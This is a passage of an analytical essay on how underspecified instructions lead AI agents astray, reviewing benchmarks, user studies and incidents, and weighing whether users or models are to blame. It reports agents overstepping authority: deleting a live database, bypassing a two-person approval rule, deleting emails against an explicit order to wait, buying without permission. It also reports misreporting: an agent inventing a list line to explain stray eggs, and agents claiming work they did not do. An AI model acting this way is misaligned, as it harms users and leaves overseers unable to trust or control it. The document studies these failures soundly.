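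Together with its context, an instruction leaves open a number of *readings*, or courses of action that fit it. Call them *r*₁ to *r*ₙ. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the agent acts on reading *r*ᵢ, and let *L*ᵢ be the cost to the user if it does. The reading the user intends costs nothing. The expected cost of giving the instruction is then:

*p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*L*ₙ

The sum measures how much an instruction's underspecification matters, so the damage from leaving out a point is how much the omission increases the sum.

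Here is the office manager's "clear out the old client files" with invented numbers.

| What the agent does | Chance | Cost (minutes) | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes files over seven years old from the archive drive, as intended | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Compresses the old files instead of deleting them | 25% | 6 | 1.5 |
| Deletes files over five years old from the archive drive | 10% | 600 | 60 |
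| Deletes files over seven years old from both drives | 5% | 240 | 12 |

The expected time lost is 73.5 minutes. Compressing the files is the most likely mistake, but it accounts for only 2% of that, while the five-year cutoff accounts for 82%.

If the manager adds one of the missing points, that rules out one of the wrong readings, and the remaining readings become proportionally more likely.

- If the manager adds "keep anything less than seven years old", the expected cost falls to 15 minutes.
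- If the manager names the archive drive, it falls to about 65 minutes.
- If the manager writes "delete" instead of "clear out", it *rises* to 96 minutes.

The last result occurs because compressing files is nearly harmless. Once the manager has ruled out compression, the agent deletes something every time, and some of those deletions are wrong. So a clearer goal can make a missing constraint more dangerous. This assumes that the other readings all become more likely by the same proportion, and a real agent might take more care once it knows it has to delete files.

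Nobody can list every reading of a real request, and a manager's table will omit any reading the manager didn't think of. But researchers can estimate some of the probabilities by giving agents deficient instructions many times and counting what they do. The damage from each mistake is harder to measure, and the main experiments don't estimate it.

### Goals, context and constraints

Huang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind with AM-Bench. They adapted its 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio, scheduling meetings and setting folder permissions, from two existing test sets. They tested two versions of DeepSeek V4, two of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses. In each harness, each model attempted all seven versions of every task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents could ask questions, but nobody answered them.

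A run succeeded if the agent both finished the task and obeyed every constraint in the complete version.

| Version of the instruction | Finished | Obeyed constraints | Both | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 |
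| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 |

An unclear goal mostly stopped the agents from finishing. The completion rate, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions of the goal, was 57.2 percentage points lower than with complete instructions. When the goal was missing, 80% of runs ended with the work unfinished and no rule broken. That wastes the user's time, but the user can usually see that the job isn't done.

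Unclear context increased token use more than any other gap. Agents used about 66,600 more *tokens* (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on average than with complete instructions, a 62% increase, but succeeded far less often. They probably used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources. In the combination that the researchers examined most closely, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, the agent consulted irrelevant sources in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context and in 1.2% of runs with complete instructions.

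When constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, while compliance fell by 73.0. With the constraints missing, agents finished slightly more often than with complete instructions, but every run that finished had broken a rule.

A missing constraint is the most dangerous of these gaps because the task still looks finished. In one test, the larger DeepSeek model wrote a report on a website's access logs twelve times in two harnesses, six times with complete instructions and six with ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports were identical to the last byte, so nobody could have learned from them that in five of the runs the agent had broken a rule about what it could open. In one run, for example, it had retrieved internal records and secret security material.

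Agents also seldom asked the user a question when constraints were missing. They did so in only 4.9% of those runs, compared with 31.8% of runs with a missing goal. A missing goal is hard to overlook because the agent has nothing to work toward, whereas an instruction with no constraints reads like an ordinary request. Huang and colleagues estimated that if each question had led to a run with complete instructions, the success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, but only from 0% to 3.2% for missing constraints.

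The 73-point drop probably exaggerates the effect of omission alone, though, because the researchers changed more than the constraint. In a meeting-scheduling task, the complete instruction forbade the agent to open protected profiles and "validation packets", and the packet tool's description included a warning that it exposed credentials and wasn't needed. The version with missing constraints left out the ban and the warning, but it also told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opened the packet was more or less doing what the instruction suggested.

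A fairer test would remove the seven-year rule and change nothing else, since an office manager who forgets the rule doesn't also invite the agent to delete recent records. The result would probably be less extreme than 0%, but agents would still have no reason to stop and ask about a rule that doesn't appear in anything they can see.

Choosing the model that does best with complete instructions doesn't solve the problem. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest average success rates across the six deficient versions.

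Huang and colleagues advise users with little time to state the constraints first, then the result they want, and then the inputs, though they did not test this advice. It suits the office request, where the constraint protects something valuable, but a letter that breaks a one-page limit takes only two minutes to fix. How much an omission matters depends on how much damage the mistake would do and how soon the user would notice it. Constraints deserve special attention because violations are often damaging and hard to see.

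### Unclear targets and possible damage

Many of the violations in AM-Bench involved opening something off-limits, but an agent that changes or deletes things can do a different kind of harm. In 2026, an agent working for the company PocketOS was reportedly doing a job in a *staging environment*, a test copy of a system. It acted on the live system instead and deleted the company's main database and backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

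*Coding Agents Are Guessing* describes this incident and introduces UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of task in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The researchers based each on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behavior of a tool. They kept the system the same and varied three features of the instruction:

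- *Intent* had four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one.
- *Target* had four levels, from the exact name of the object to a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several objects.
- *Blast radius*, meaning how far a mistake could spread, had two levels. The action was either on something contained or on a shared or live system where nobody could undo it.

The combinations make 2,208 instructions in total. The agents ran without asking for approval at each step, and a program compared the system before and after to identify their changes. A run counted as a safe success if the agent did the intended thing to the intended object and nothing more.

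| What varied, from lowest to highest level | Runs in which the agent acted | Safe successes among those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Target, from exact to unclear | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% |
| Intent, from explicit to vague | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% |
| Blast radius, from contained to shared | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

An unclear target did much more harm than a vaguely worded aim. An agent can often work out what to do when only one object fits the instruction, but the wording gives it no way to choose among several. "Clear out" is vague, but an agent that can see a single folder of expired files will probably guess what it means. If each drive has a folder named "Clients", the agent can't tell which one to delete, even if the word "delete" is clear.

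The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because one step of vagueness about intent may not equal one step about the target. When several objects fit a phrase equally well, nobody could choose correctly every time, so the instruction itself partly explains the low rate of safe success. It is more worrying that agents still acted in 59.5% of runs when the target was least clear.

Blast radius, the amount of damage a mistake could do, had almost no effect on whether the agents acted or how well. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* suggests this is because a dangerous setting doesn't present the agent with a missing fact to ask about. Users therefore can't count on an agent to make up for a short instruction by taking more care when the stakes are high.

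Other systems may do better. The blast-radius test had only two levels, which differed only in the instruction's wording. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small, and newer models have since overtaken them. A harness that required approval for irreversible actions would also have prevented some of the damage.

Leaving out which file to delete is usually much more serious than leaving out which file to read. In AM-Bench, unclear context wasted tokens but seldom led agents to break rules. In UnderSpecBench, missing context about the target, such as which drive was meant, was the main source of harm. The results probably differ because the missing context in AM-Bench was often a source to read, such as the right sales records for a report, while in UnderSpecBench it was the object to change. An agent that reads the wrong file can still go on to read the right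 one.

The kind of system matters as well. In most areas the benchmark covers, agents exceeded the intended scope in 14% to 38% of runs. They did so in 59.8% of runs on tasks that control live traffic and new releases, and in 77.2% on tasks involving infrastructure and monitoring. These tasks often involve a shared setting, so a change meant for one object affects many. In an office, an instruction just as vague as before could lead an agent to free up space by shortening the automatic deletion period for every department.

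Overall, agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 27% to 46% of runs, depending on the model and harness. Among runs in which they acted, the range was 56% to 68%.

How often an agent asked the user a question depended on the model and the harness. Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs under one harness and 44.5% under another, while DeepSeek V4 asked in only 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under Codex, OpenAI's harness, and in 10.5% under OpenCode, an open alternative, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a trial run. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking an obvious option, but they didn't test this.

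Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions under Codex than under OpenCode, but it overstepped about as often (32.6% of runs compared with 32.2%) and had fewer safe successes (15.5% compared with 25.3%). The additional questions seem mostly to have replaced correct actions and harmless plans, so when an agent asks matters as much as how often it asks.

### Which gaps models fill

Most requests leave out far more than a target or a rule. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated only ten of the requirements for its job, but the outputs were checked against all 20.

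A requirement counted as guessed if at least 98% of outputs met it when the prompt didn't mention it. This happened in 41.1% of cases. Models guessed 70.7% of format requirements, such as opening with a summary, because training has made these habits nearly universal. They guessed only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveler about the weather. Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case.

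The seven-year rule is also a conditional requirement, since it applies only to some files. A manager who has watched an agent format a dozen letters correctly has learned very little about whether it will follow such a rule.

People also specify things that models would get right anyway. Some of the 60 requirements came from prompts developers had written for real products, and models met 65.2% of these even when the researchers left them out. The developers could have dropped many of them and used the space for requirements that models miss.

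Relying on a model to guess unstated requirements is risky because its guesses are unstable. How often a model met an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as it did for a stated one. Model updates could also undo a good guess. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the share for stated ones. After one small update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. Users who hadn't asked for skimmable text because the model always produced it would have had no warning.

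The researchers kept a requirement if at least one of three people thought it important, so these figures describe what some users might want rather than what a particular user would insist on. The models are from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones very likely guess more of these requirements, though they still can't guess a fact that only the user knows.

Stating every requirement avoids omissions, but the models followed requirements less reliably when a prompt contained many of them. They met a single requirement 98.7% of the time. When a prompt contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average, and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, such as two rules about layout. The models met others less often for no obvious reason. For example, GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to follow a request for analogies and examples.

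This makes it risky to add requirements the model would have met anyway, because they can crowd out the ones it needs to be told. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that searched for the best set of requirements to state and left out the rest. It raised Llama's average score by 3.8% and made the prompts more than 40% shorter. The program could try many combinations and check the results, which someone typing a single request can't do.

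The problem may have eased for short lists of constraints. When given complete instructions, the 2026 agents in AM-Bench broke a constraint in only 1.3% of runs. This suggests a current agent can handle the few constraints an ordinary task needs, so someone worried about length would do better to cut points about style than points about what the agent should leave alone.

### Adding requirements later

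Many users start with a short request and add the rest as needed. The agent has all the information by the end, so the early omission might seem harmless.

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. One example asks for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift followed by 15 minutes of Maroon 5. In the split version, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then mentions each artist, and only later says how to divide the time. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving math problems.

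Models performed 39% worse on average when the information arrived one piece at a time. When they received all the pieces at once, as a list, they did 95.1% as well as with the original instruction, so splitting it had not lost any important information.

Most of the loss was in consistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared the best and worst runs. The score near the top of the range fell by about 16%, while the gap between the top and the bottom more than doubled. Models could still do the task, but their success on any given run depended much more on chance. According to Laban and colleagues, the models tended to answer too early, using assumptions in place of missing details, and then relied on those first answers even after the user had supplied the facts. Splitting an instruction into just two parts was enough to cause the problem.

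Repeating at each turn everything the user had said so far recovered only part of the loss, and telling the model to expect an incomplete request improved results by about 1%. The researchers advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with all their requirements in one message.

The models in that experiment are now old, but several newer tests have found the same pattern, with smaller losses in some areas. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on newer models and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

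Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same tasks on five models. The loss was 19.3 points for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 13.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. They also replayed finished conversations after replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". This raised the score by 22.3 points on tasks that call software tools, so the model's own earlier replies had been causing errors. It lowered the score by 13.3 points on code, presumably because the earlier drafts contained useful work.

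The improvement is very uneven. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 414 tasks, and average accuracy fell from 91.7% with a single message to 55.4% over several turns. Two small, older models pulled the average down. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% on code, but from 94% to 43% on database queries and from 87% to 41% on tasks that call tools. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 95% to 51% on the tool tasks. The tool results are more relevant to someone who delegates office jobs, since agents work by calling tools.

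Chen and colleagues also had the simulated user suggest a change and then reject it. The task stayed the same, but accuracy fell by a further 8 points, and the new errors often contained the rejected idea. A manager who types "maybe use ten years instead" and then "no, stick with seven" may get a worse result than one who never mentioned ten.

The damage seems smaller when models answer questions from documents. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models that searched a collection of documents before replying. Revealing a question gradually lowered the quality of their answers by 11.7% on average.

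One large test found the opposite. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading models 61 programming jobs in existing software projects. The models completed 40.3% of the jobs when they got all the requirements at the start and 51.6% when they got them in stages. GPT-6 Astra improved from 59.0% to 68.9%. This was partly because each new request gave the agent another full working session, with more chances to test and fix its code. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of receiving information late.

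The type of task probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Feng and colleagues designed each job so that every stage added to a working program, whereas in the playlist example each new fact can change the whole answer. Laban and colleagues expected the greatest losses on tasks where new information forces the model to revise everything it has done. Even in the programming jobs, later work broke 11.4% of the requirements the program had already met, and when a stage failed, the agent fully repaired it within two corrections only 15.4% of the time.

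The office manager can most safely leave for later the instructions that add to the job, such as a second folder to clear after the first. The seven-year rule has to come before the agent starts deleting, because afterwards the files it should have kept may be gone.

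## Whether the user or the model caused the failure

Suppose an agent deletes six-year-old client records that the firm had to keep for seven years. The manager never mentioned the rule, and the agent never asked how long the firm keeps its records. Either could have prevented the loss, so it isn't obvious whose failure it was.

### Two tests

One way to tell whether the user or the model caused a failure is to change either the instruction or its reader and keep the other the same. The failure is *user-side* if the same model would have succeeded with a complete instruction (the *instruction test*). It is *model-side* if a careful human would have succeeded with the original instruction (the *reader test*). It is *joint* if either change alone would have been enough.

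Both tests need limits, because a long enough instruction would prevent almost any failure. The agent that sent Daniel $30, instead of requesting it from him as the user had asked, might have got it right if the user had added "and don't send him any money". But the user had already said what they wanted. An instruction should therefore count as complete if it states everything the user intends once, even if it doesn't warn against mistakes in carrying it out.

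The human reader should have the same documents, tools and permissions as the agent, and the same opportunity to ask questions. If the seven-year rule isn't written anywhere the reader can look, a reader who can't ask questions is unlikely to follow it, so the loss of the records is user-side. A reader who can ask how long the firm keeps its records would probably save them, so the loss would be joint.

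Researchers have run something like each test. AM-Bench is in effect an instruction test, but no human attempts its tasks. Pickering and colleagues ran something closer to a reader test. GPT-4 understood their task descriptions better than people did, so replacing the model with a person would have led to more misunderstanding. But the people were ordinary online participants, who may have read less carefully than a human assistant whose job depended on the answer.

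### Dividing up the failures

Suppose a firm has 100 branches, and every branch manager types "clear out the old client files" to the same agent. In 40 branches the job goes wrong. The firm then repeats the job on copies of the drives, with full instructions, with careful human assistants in place of the agent, and with both. These are the invented failure rates:

| | Six-word instruction | Full instruction |
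|---|---|---|
| Agent | 40% | 10% |
| Careful human | 15% | 2% |

The full instruction removes 30 percentage points of failure, and the careful human removes 25. If the two repairs dealt with different failures, together they would remove 55 points, which is more than there are. They actually remove 38, so they overlap by 17. Assuming that no branch needed both repairs, the 40 failures break down as follows:

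- In 13 branches, only a full instruction would have prevented the failure.
- In 8, only a careful human would have prevented it.
- In 17, either would have prevented it.
- In 2, the job would have gone wrong anyway, perhaps because somebody had put the wrong date on a file.

The split of failures between the users and the model depends on which repair the firm makes first. If it completes the instructions first, failure falls from 40% to 10%, which assigns 30 percentage points to the users. Replacing the agent then removes only 8 more. If the firm replaces the agent first, failure falls from 40% to 15%, which assigns 25 points to the model, and completing the instructions then removes another 13.

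Averaging over the two orders attributes (30 + 13) / 2 = 21.5 points to the users and (25 + 8) / 2 = 16.5 to the model. These add up to the 38 points that the repairs remove together. Economists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in the 1950s to divide what several people have achieved together.

Here it splits the 17 joint failures equally, which gives the users 21.5 failures (13 + 8.5) and the model 16.5 (8 + 8.5). The equal split is a convention, and the experiment provides no evidence for it. Someone who thinks users should always spell out what they want could assign all 17 to the users, giving them 30 and the model 8, while someone who thinks an agent should do whatever a competent assistant would do could assign all 17 to the model, giving the users 13 and the model 25.

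The shares also change when the users do nothing differently. Suppose the managers type the same words as before, but the firm switches to a better agent, which fails 20% of the time with a six-word instruction and 8% with a full one. By the same calculation, the users' share falls from 21.5 points to 12.5.

### Cause, blame and prevention

The managers in the last example are no less careless than they were with the old agent, so their share of the cause can't measure their blame. A person causes a failure if acting differently would have prevented it, and is to blame if they also did less than we could reasonably expect of them. A new manager who has never heard of the seven-year rule helps cause the loss of the records by not mentioning the rule, but may deserve little blame, especially if nobody at the firm explained it.

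When the model contributes to a failure, people are still to blame, such as those who trained it, built its harness or decided to deploy it. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that the researcher Kate Crawford complains that companies avoid this blame by saying that "the algorithm did it". Saying that the user should have written a better prompt can serve the same purpose.

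The person best placed to prevent a failure is the one who can do it with the least effort, who may not have caused it or deserve blame for it. If a full instruction takes six minutes to write, 100 managers spend ten hours in total each time they clear out files. Whoever runs the harness might need to spend only an hour, once, to have deleted files sent to a recoverable bin. The agent would make just as many mistakes, but the branches could undo them. With either test, we would miss this person, because both tests leave the harness unchanged.

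In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that how an agent is set up largely decides what people can notice, stop and undo when it fails. They sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure, and found every kind both where a user took part in each step and where the agent worked largely alone. How far the damage spread and whether anyone could reverse it varied with the agent's independence. In one incident, Amazon's agent Kiro was supposed to fix a bug. It had an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, cutting off customers who had never given it an instruction.

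The argument is plausible, but incident reports are weak support for it. They seldom record how an agent was set up, and they don't compare the same agent doing the same job under different setups.

### Friction in ordinary conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to sort problems in real conversations with AI by their source. The researchers studied 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on its website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic ran its own analysis tool, Clio, on the conversations. Clio had a language model answer the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the researchers saw only grouped results.

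Most requests were loosely specified. The model rated how precise each user's language was, and the most common score was 2, meaning a general direction that "lacks precision". The average was 2.74, and even a score of 3 means that key constraints are missing. About 41% of conversations got the lowest score for dividing up the work, because the user asked for everything at once.

Users were somewhat more precise when more was at stake. Irreversible tasks and those with major financial, legal or public consequences scored 1.21 times as high for precision as tasks with no lasting consequences. Convers
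ation length increased much more, from 6.5 turns to 12.4. People with serious tasks therefore seem to have dealt with gaps mainly by talking longer, which is harder to do with an agent that has already acted.

The researchers defined *friction* as anything that slows or blocks the user's progress, and the model found some in 49.7% of conversations. It then named the main source:

| Source of the friction | Share of conversations with friction |
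|---|---|
| User | 19.4% |
| Model | 38.6% |
| Both | 42.0% |

Nearly all the friction caused by users came from underspecified requests (18.8%), and the rest came from hostile intent. When the model caused the friction, it usually couldn't do what the user wanted (28.5%) or had made something up (8.3%). When both contributed, the user left something out and the model then misread the request. Underspecification was therefore present in about 61% of the conversations with friction, and in about 30% of all conversations.

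This doesn't mean fuller instructions would have rescued 30% of conversations. Friction includes a round of clarifying questions that ends well, and the researchers point out that it often leads to a better result. The 42% with a mixed source aren't all joint failures either. If a careful human would also have misread the request, the reader test would attribute the failure to the user.

The division also depends on a language model's judgment about causes rather than on rerunning the conversation with something changed. Since most requests are loosely worded, a model asked to explain a problem can nearly always find something the user left out. Comparing friction rates for loosely and precisely worded requests of the same kind would give better evidence of whether the wording mattered.

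The researchers checked the labels only lightly. For each question, they labeled ten conversations from the WildChat collection by hand and compared their labels with those of the model Claude Haiku 4.5, which at first agreed 56% of the time. They then revised the wording until the two matched on every conversation in the sample. Because they fitted the wording to those ten conversations, the match doesn't show how often the labels are right on new ones. The paper also gives the precision scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 6 in others. The longer scale is probably correct, because the researchers explain that they added a point to stop the model from choosing 3 by default. The average of 2.74 is well below the middle of that scale, but only slightly below the middle of the shorter one.

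The data did not include Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The shares could be quite different for agents, because when a chatbot misreads a request, the user can reject its answer.

Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. In about half, they repaired the problem by correcting the model or supplying what was missing, and in 22.3% they restated the request. Repairs led to a productive outcome 61.8% of the time, and questions meant to clear up a misunderstanding did so 67.1% of the time. Challenging the model's reasoning had one of the highest success rates, at 81.5%. Changing only the wording worked less well, and failed outright in 19.8% of cases. This fits Lucchetti and colleagues' finding that students who reworked their prompts without adding information tended to stay stuck. However, users can correct a problem only if they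 have understood it, and those problems may be easier to solve, which would make repair look more effective than it is.

Only 0.8% started again within the same conversation. The data couldn't show how many opened a new one, which is what Laban and colleagues advise.

### When the user has not decided

Some users can't give complete instructions because they haven't yet decided what they want. The instruction test can't be applied to them. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the failure in these cases is the AI's, and they call it a failure of *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to.

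The term "Fantasia interaction" comes from Disney's film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to do his chores and falls asleep while it floods the room. In such an interaction, the system treats a request as a full statement of what the user wants and makes decisions that the user hasn't reached yet. For example, someone with a vague idea for an essay asks for a draft and gets a finished essay whose argument, structure and tone they never chose.

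Mickey is a poor example because he knows he doesn't want a flood and would say so if asked. His instruction is an ordinary case of a missing constraint.

Jo and colleagues describe three ways such an interaction goes wrong. The system may execute a request before the user's intent has formed. The user may feel satisfied at the time but end up worse off, like a student who gets the answers to a problem set and learns nothing. Or the user may fixate on the first draft, as Subramonyam and colleagues also warned.

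Explanations for the failure involve both users and developers. The users' reasons include a preference for quick results and the belief that a hidden mind in the machine understands what they mean. Developers train models to give one complete answer and provide a single text box, which encourages quick requests. Subscriptions also make each additional prompt feel free.

Jo and colleagues find the usual remedy, training models to ask clarifying questions, inadequate because it assumes that the user has an answer. They tried two such systems. One often produced polished work before the user had made the main decisions, and the other tended to ask generic questions that delayed any help. The scenarios were hand-picked, so they illustrate the problems but don't show how common they are. Jo and colleagues would instead have the system work out what stage the user has reached, help frame ideas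 at the beginning, and write drafts only once there is an outline.

One reply is that no reader can recover what the user never signalled. Two people type "Write a toast for Taylor". One has decided on a short, funny toast and the other has no idea what to say. If the context is also identical, any reader, human or machine, has to respond to both in the same way.

The reply is correct about each user, but a model answers the same kind of request from many people, and its developers can find out how often those people are undecided. Let *q* be the share who are undecided, *H* the minutes each of them loses if the model commits to one reading, and *c* the minutes a decided user loses to an unnecessary question or list of options. If a question or list of options saves undecided users all of that lost time, the model should offer one when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*.

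If 30% of users are undecided, and committing wastes 10 minutes for each of them while pausing wastes 1 minute for each of the others, then committing wastes an average of 3 minutes per request and pausing wastes 0.7. A model that always commits would be making a mistake, even if it couldn't tell which users were undecided. The reader test leads to the same conclusion, because a person who writes toasts for a living would ask about Taylor before starting.

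The Fantasia argument is weaker for drafts, because a draft often helps people decide, as it did for the participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* A quick draft that they can throw away is a way of pausing. The argument is strongest for agents, which can take actions that can't be undone, such as a permanent deletion. It is also weakened by Jo and colleagues' choice of examples, which are mostly about writing, advice and schoolwork.

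If the student who gets the answers to a problem set would still want only the answers after thinking about it, the model has done what the student intended. Calling that an alignment failure assumes that alignment includes serving people's long-term interests against their wishes. There may be good reasons to want that from a tutor, but they don't depend on the instruction being incomplete.

### Failures as users describe them

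In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI tools. They looked for users' complaints about *delegation failures*, in which an agent does a job differently from how the user expected. They excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the job. Using a language model, they found 6,623 reports of such failures in 4,367 posts. The resulting classification, MANDATE, has 23 categories in seven groups.

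| Group | Share of reports | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | The agent runs on without progress, costs too much or stops early |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or departs from an agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports work that it didn't do |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | It acts outside the task or without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | It flatters the user or sounds too certain |
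| Exposed information | 2.5% | It reveals private data |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | It passes a check without doing what the check is for |

By this account, users are seldom at fault. In 13.0% of the reports, the agent ignored an explicit instruction, so the user had by definition said what they wanted. Nobody should have to tell an agent not to report work it hasn't done. A fuller instruction might have helped in roughly a quarter of the reports, where the agent went beyond the task, failed to ask, planned something unnecessary or used more resources than the user expected.

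Shao and colleagues, by contrast, found underspecification in about 61% of conversations with friction. Chatbots and agents may well fail in different ways, but the two studies also judge failure from different evidence. MANDATE defines failure by the user's expectations and has no category for a user who forgot to mention something. People who overestimate their own clarity will often think the agent ignored an instruction they never gave. The model that labeled the Claude conversations had access to what the user typed but not to what the user had in mind, so it may have attributed too many problems to the wording.

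The shares in the table don't show how often each failure happens, since people post on Reddit about what annoys or surprises them. When 73 experienced users read descriptions of the failures and said which ones they had met, their answers barely correlated with the Reddit shares. They also thought the most serious kinds of failure were the hardest to notice. They considered it both serious and hard to notice when an agent takes a consequential step without asking.

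The same people described what they would do, or had done, after a failure. The most common long-term remedy was changing their instructions, at 36%, followed in some groups of failure by tightening permissions or checking the work themselves. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it should have, threw the changes away and did the job by hand, then became "very explicit about scope boundaries" and stopped trusting the agent's summaries. Users write fuller instructions even when they think the agent was at fault, which makes sense because the instruction is the part they control.

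### Eggs and an inbox

In November 2026, an investor named Matt Smith posted that his AI shopping agent had got him 72 eggs. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes his exchange with the agent. Smith had given it a photo of his shopping list, and it had put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart. When he asked why, it suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, but the list had no such line.

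The model caused this failure. Smith didn't need to mention eggs, because leaving an item off a shopping list is how people show that they don't want it. A careful shopper would have bought none. Smith could have added "buy only what is on the list", but that would only have warned against a mistake, since the list already showed that he didn't want eggs.

Smith might still have prevented it by looking at the cart, since the agent referred to "the cart you checked out". But the only evidence for this is the agent's own account, and the agent had just explained its mistake by citing a line that didn't exist.

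In an earlier, less clear-cut case, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and his logins for grocery services, and it ordered the eggs without his permission. Adding "but don't buy them" would probably have prevented this, but a careful human would at least have checked before spending someone else's money. Fowler and Operator therefore both contributed to the failure, though Fowler deserves little of the blame because "find" doesn't ordinarily mean "buy".

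Summer Yue's case is different because she told her agent the constraint that it broke. Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to look through her email. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes posts in which she says she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted hundreds of emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she orders it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to shut it down.

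Yue attributed the failure to *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long job fills that space, the harness replaces earlier material with a shorter summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she wrote that the summary left out her instruction. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which supports her explanation, though her real inbox may have differed in other ways. She also said that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

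The instruction already included the order to wait, so a more complete one wouldn't have prevented the failure. A human assistant wouldn't forget that order just because there was a lot of mail. The failure was therefore on the model's side, but if Yue is right about compaction, the fault was in how the harness managed the context, and a more capable model might have done the same after losing the instruction.

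Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident. Tom's Hardware reports that some commenters were harsher, pointing out that she had given the order only in the chat, where compaction was almost bound to remove it eventually. That criticism is fair for a specialist, but much less fair for an ordinary user, who has no reason to suspect that an agent can lose an instruction it has already acknowledged.

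She expected the agent to remember an order for as long as the job lasted. Like the hidden-mind belief, this mistake came from expecting the agent to work as a person would, though she did tell it what she wanted and didn't leave it to guess. The harness's developers could have protected her more easily than she could have protected herself. They could have made the harness copy standing orders into every summary or block deletions until she approved them, and either would have worked for users who had never heard of compaction.

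### Agents that exceed their authority

These cases became news because they are striking, so they can't show how often agents overstep. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, a study from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorized, and built 286 test tasks from them. Each task came with the user's instruction, a description of success and a list of actions the user had not authorized. Four models attempted every task once at each combination of two reasoning effort levels and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

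The agents took an unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, the reasoning effort and the harness. Unauthorized actions were about as common in successful runs (19.1%) as in all runs. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high).

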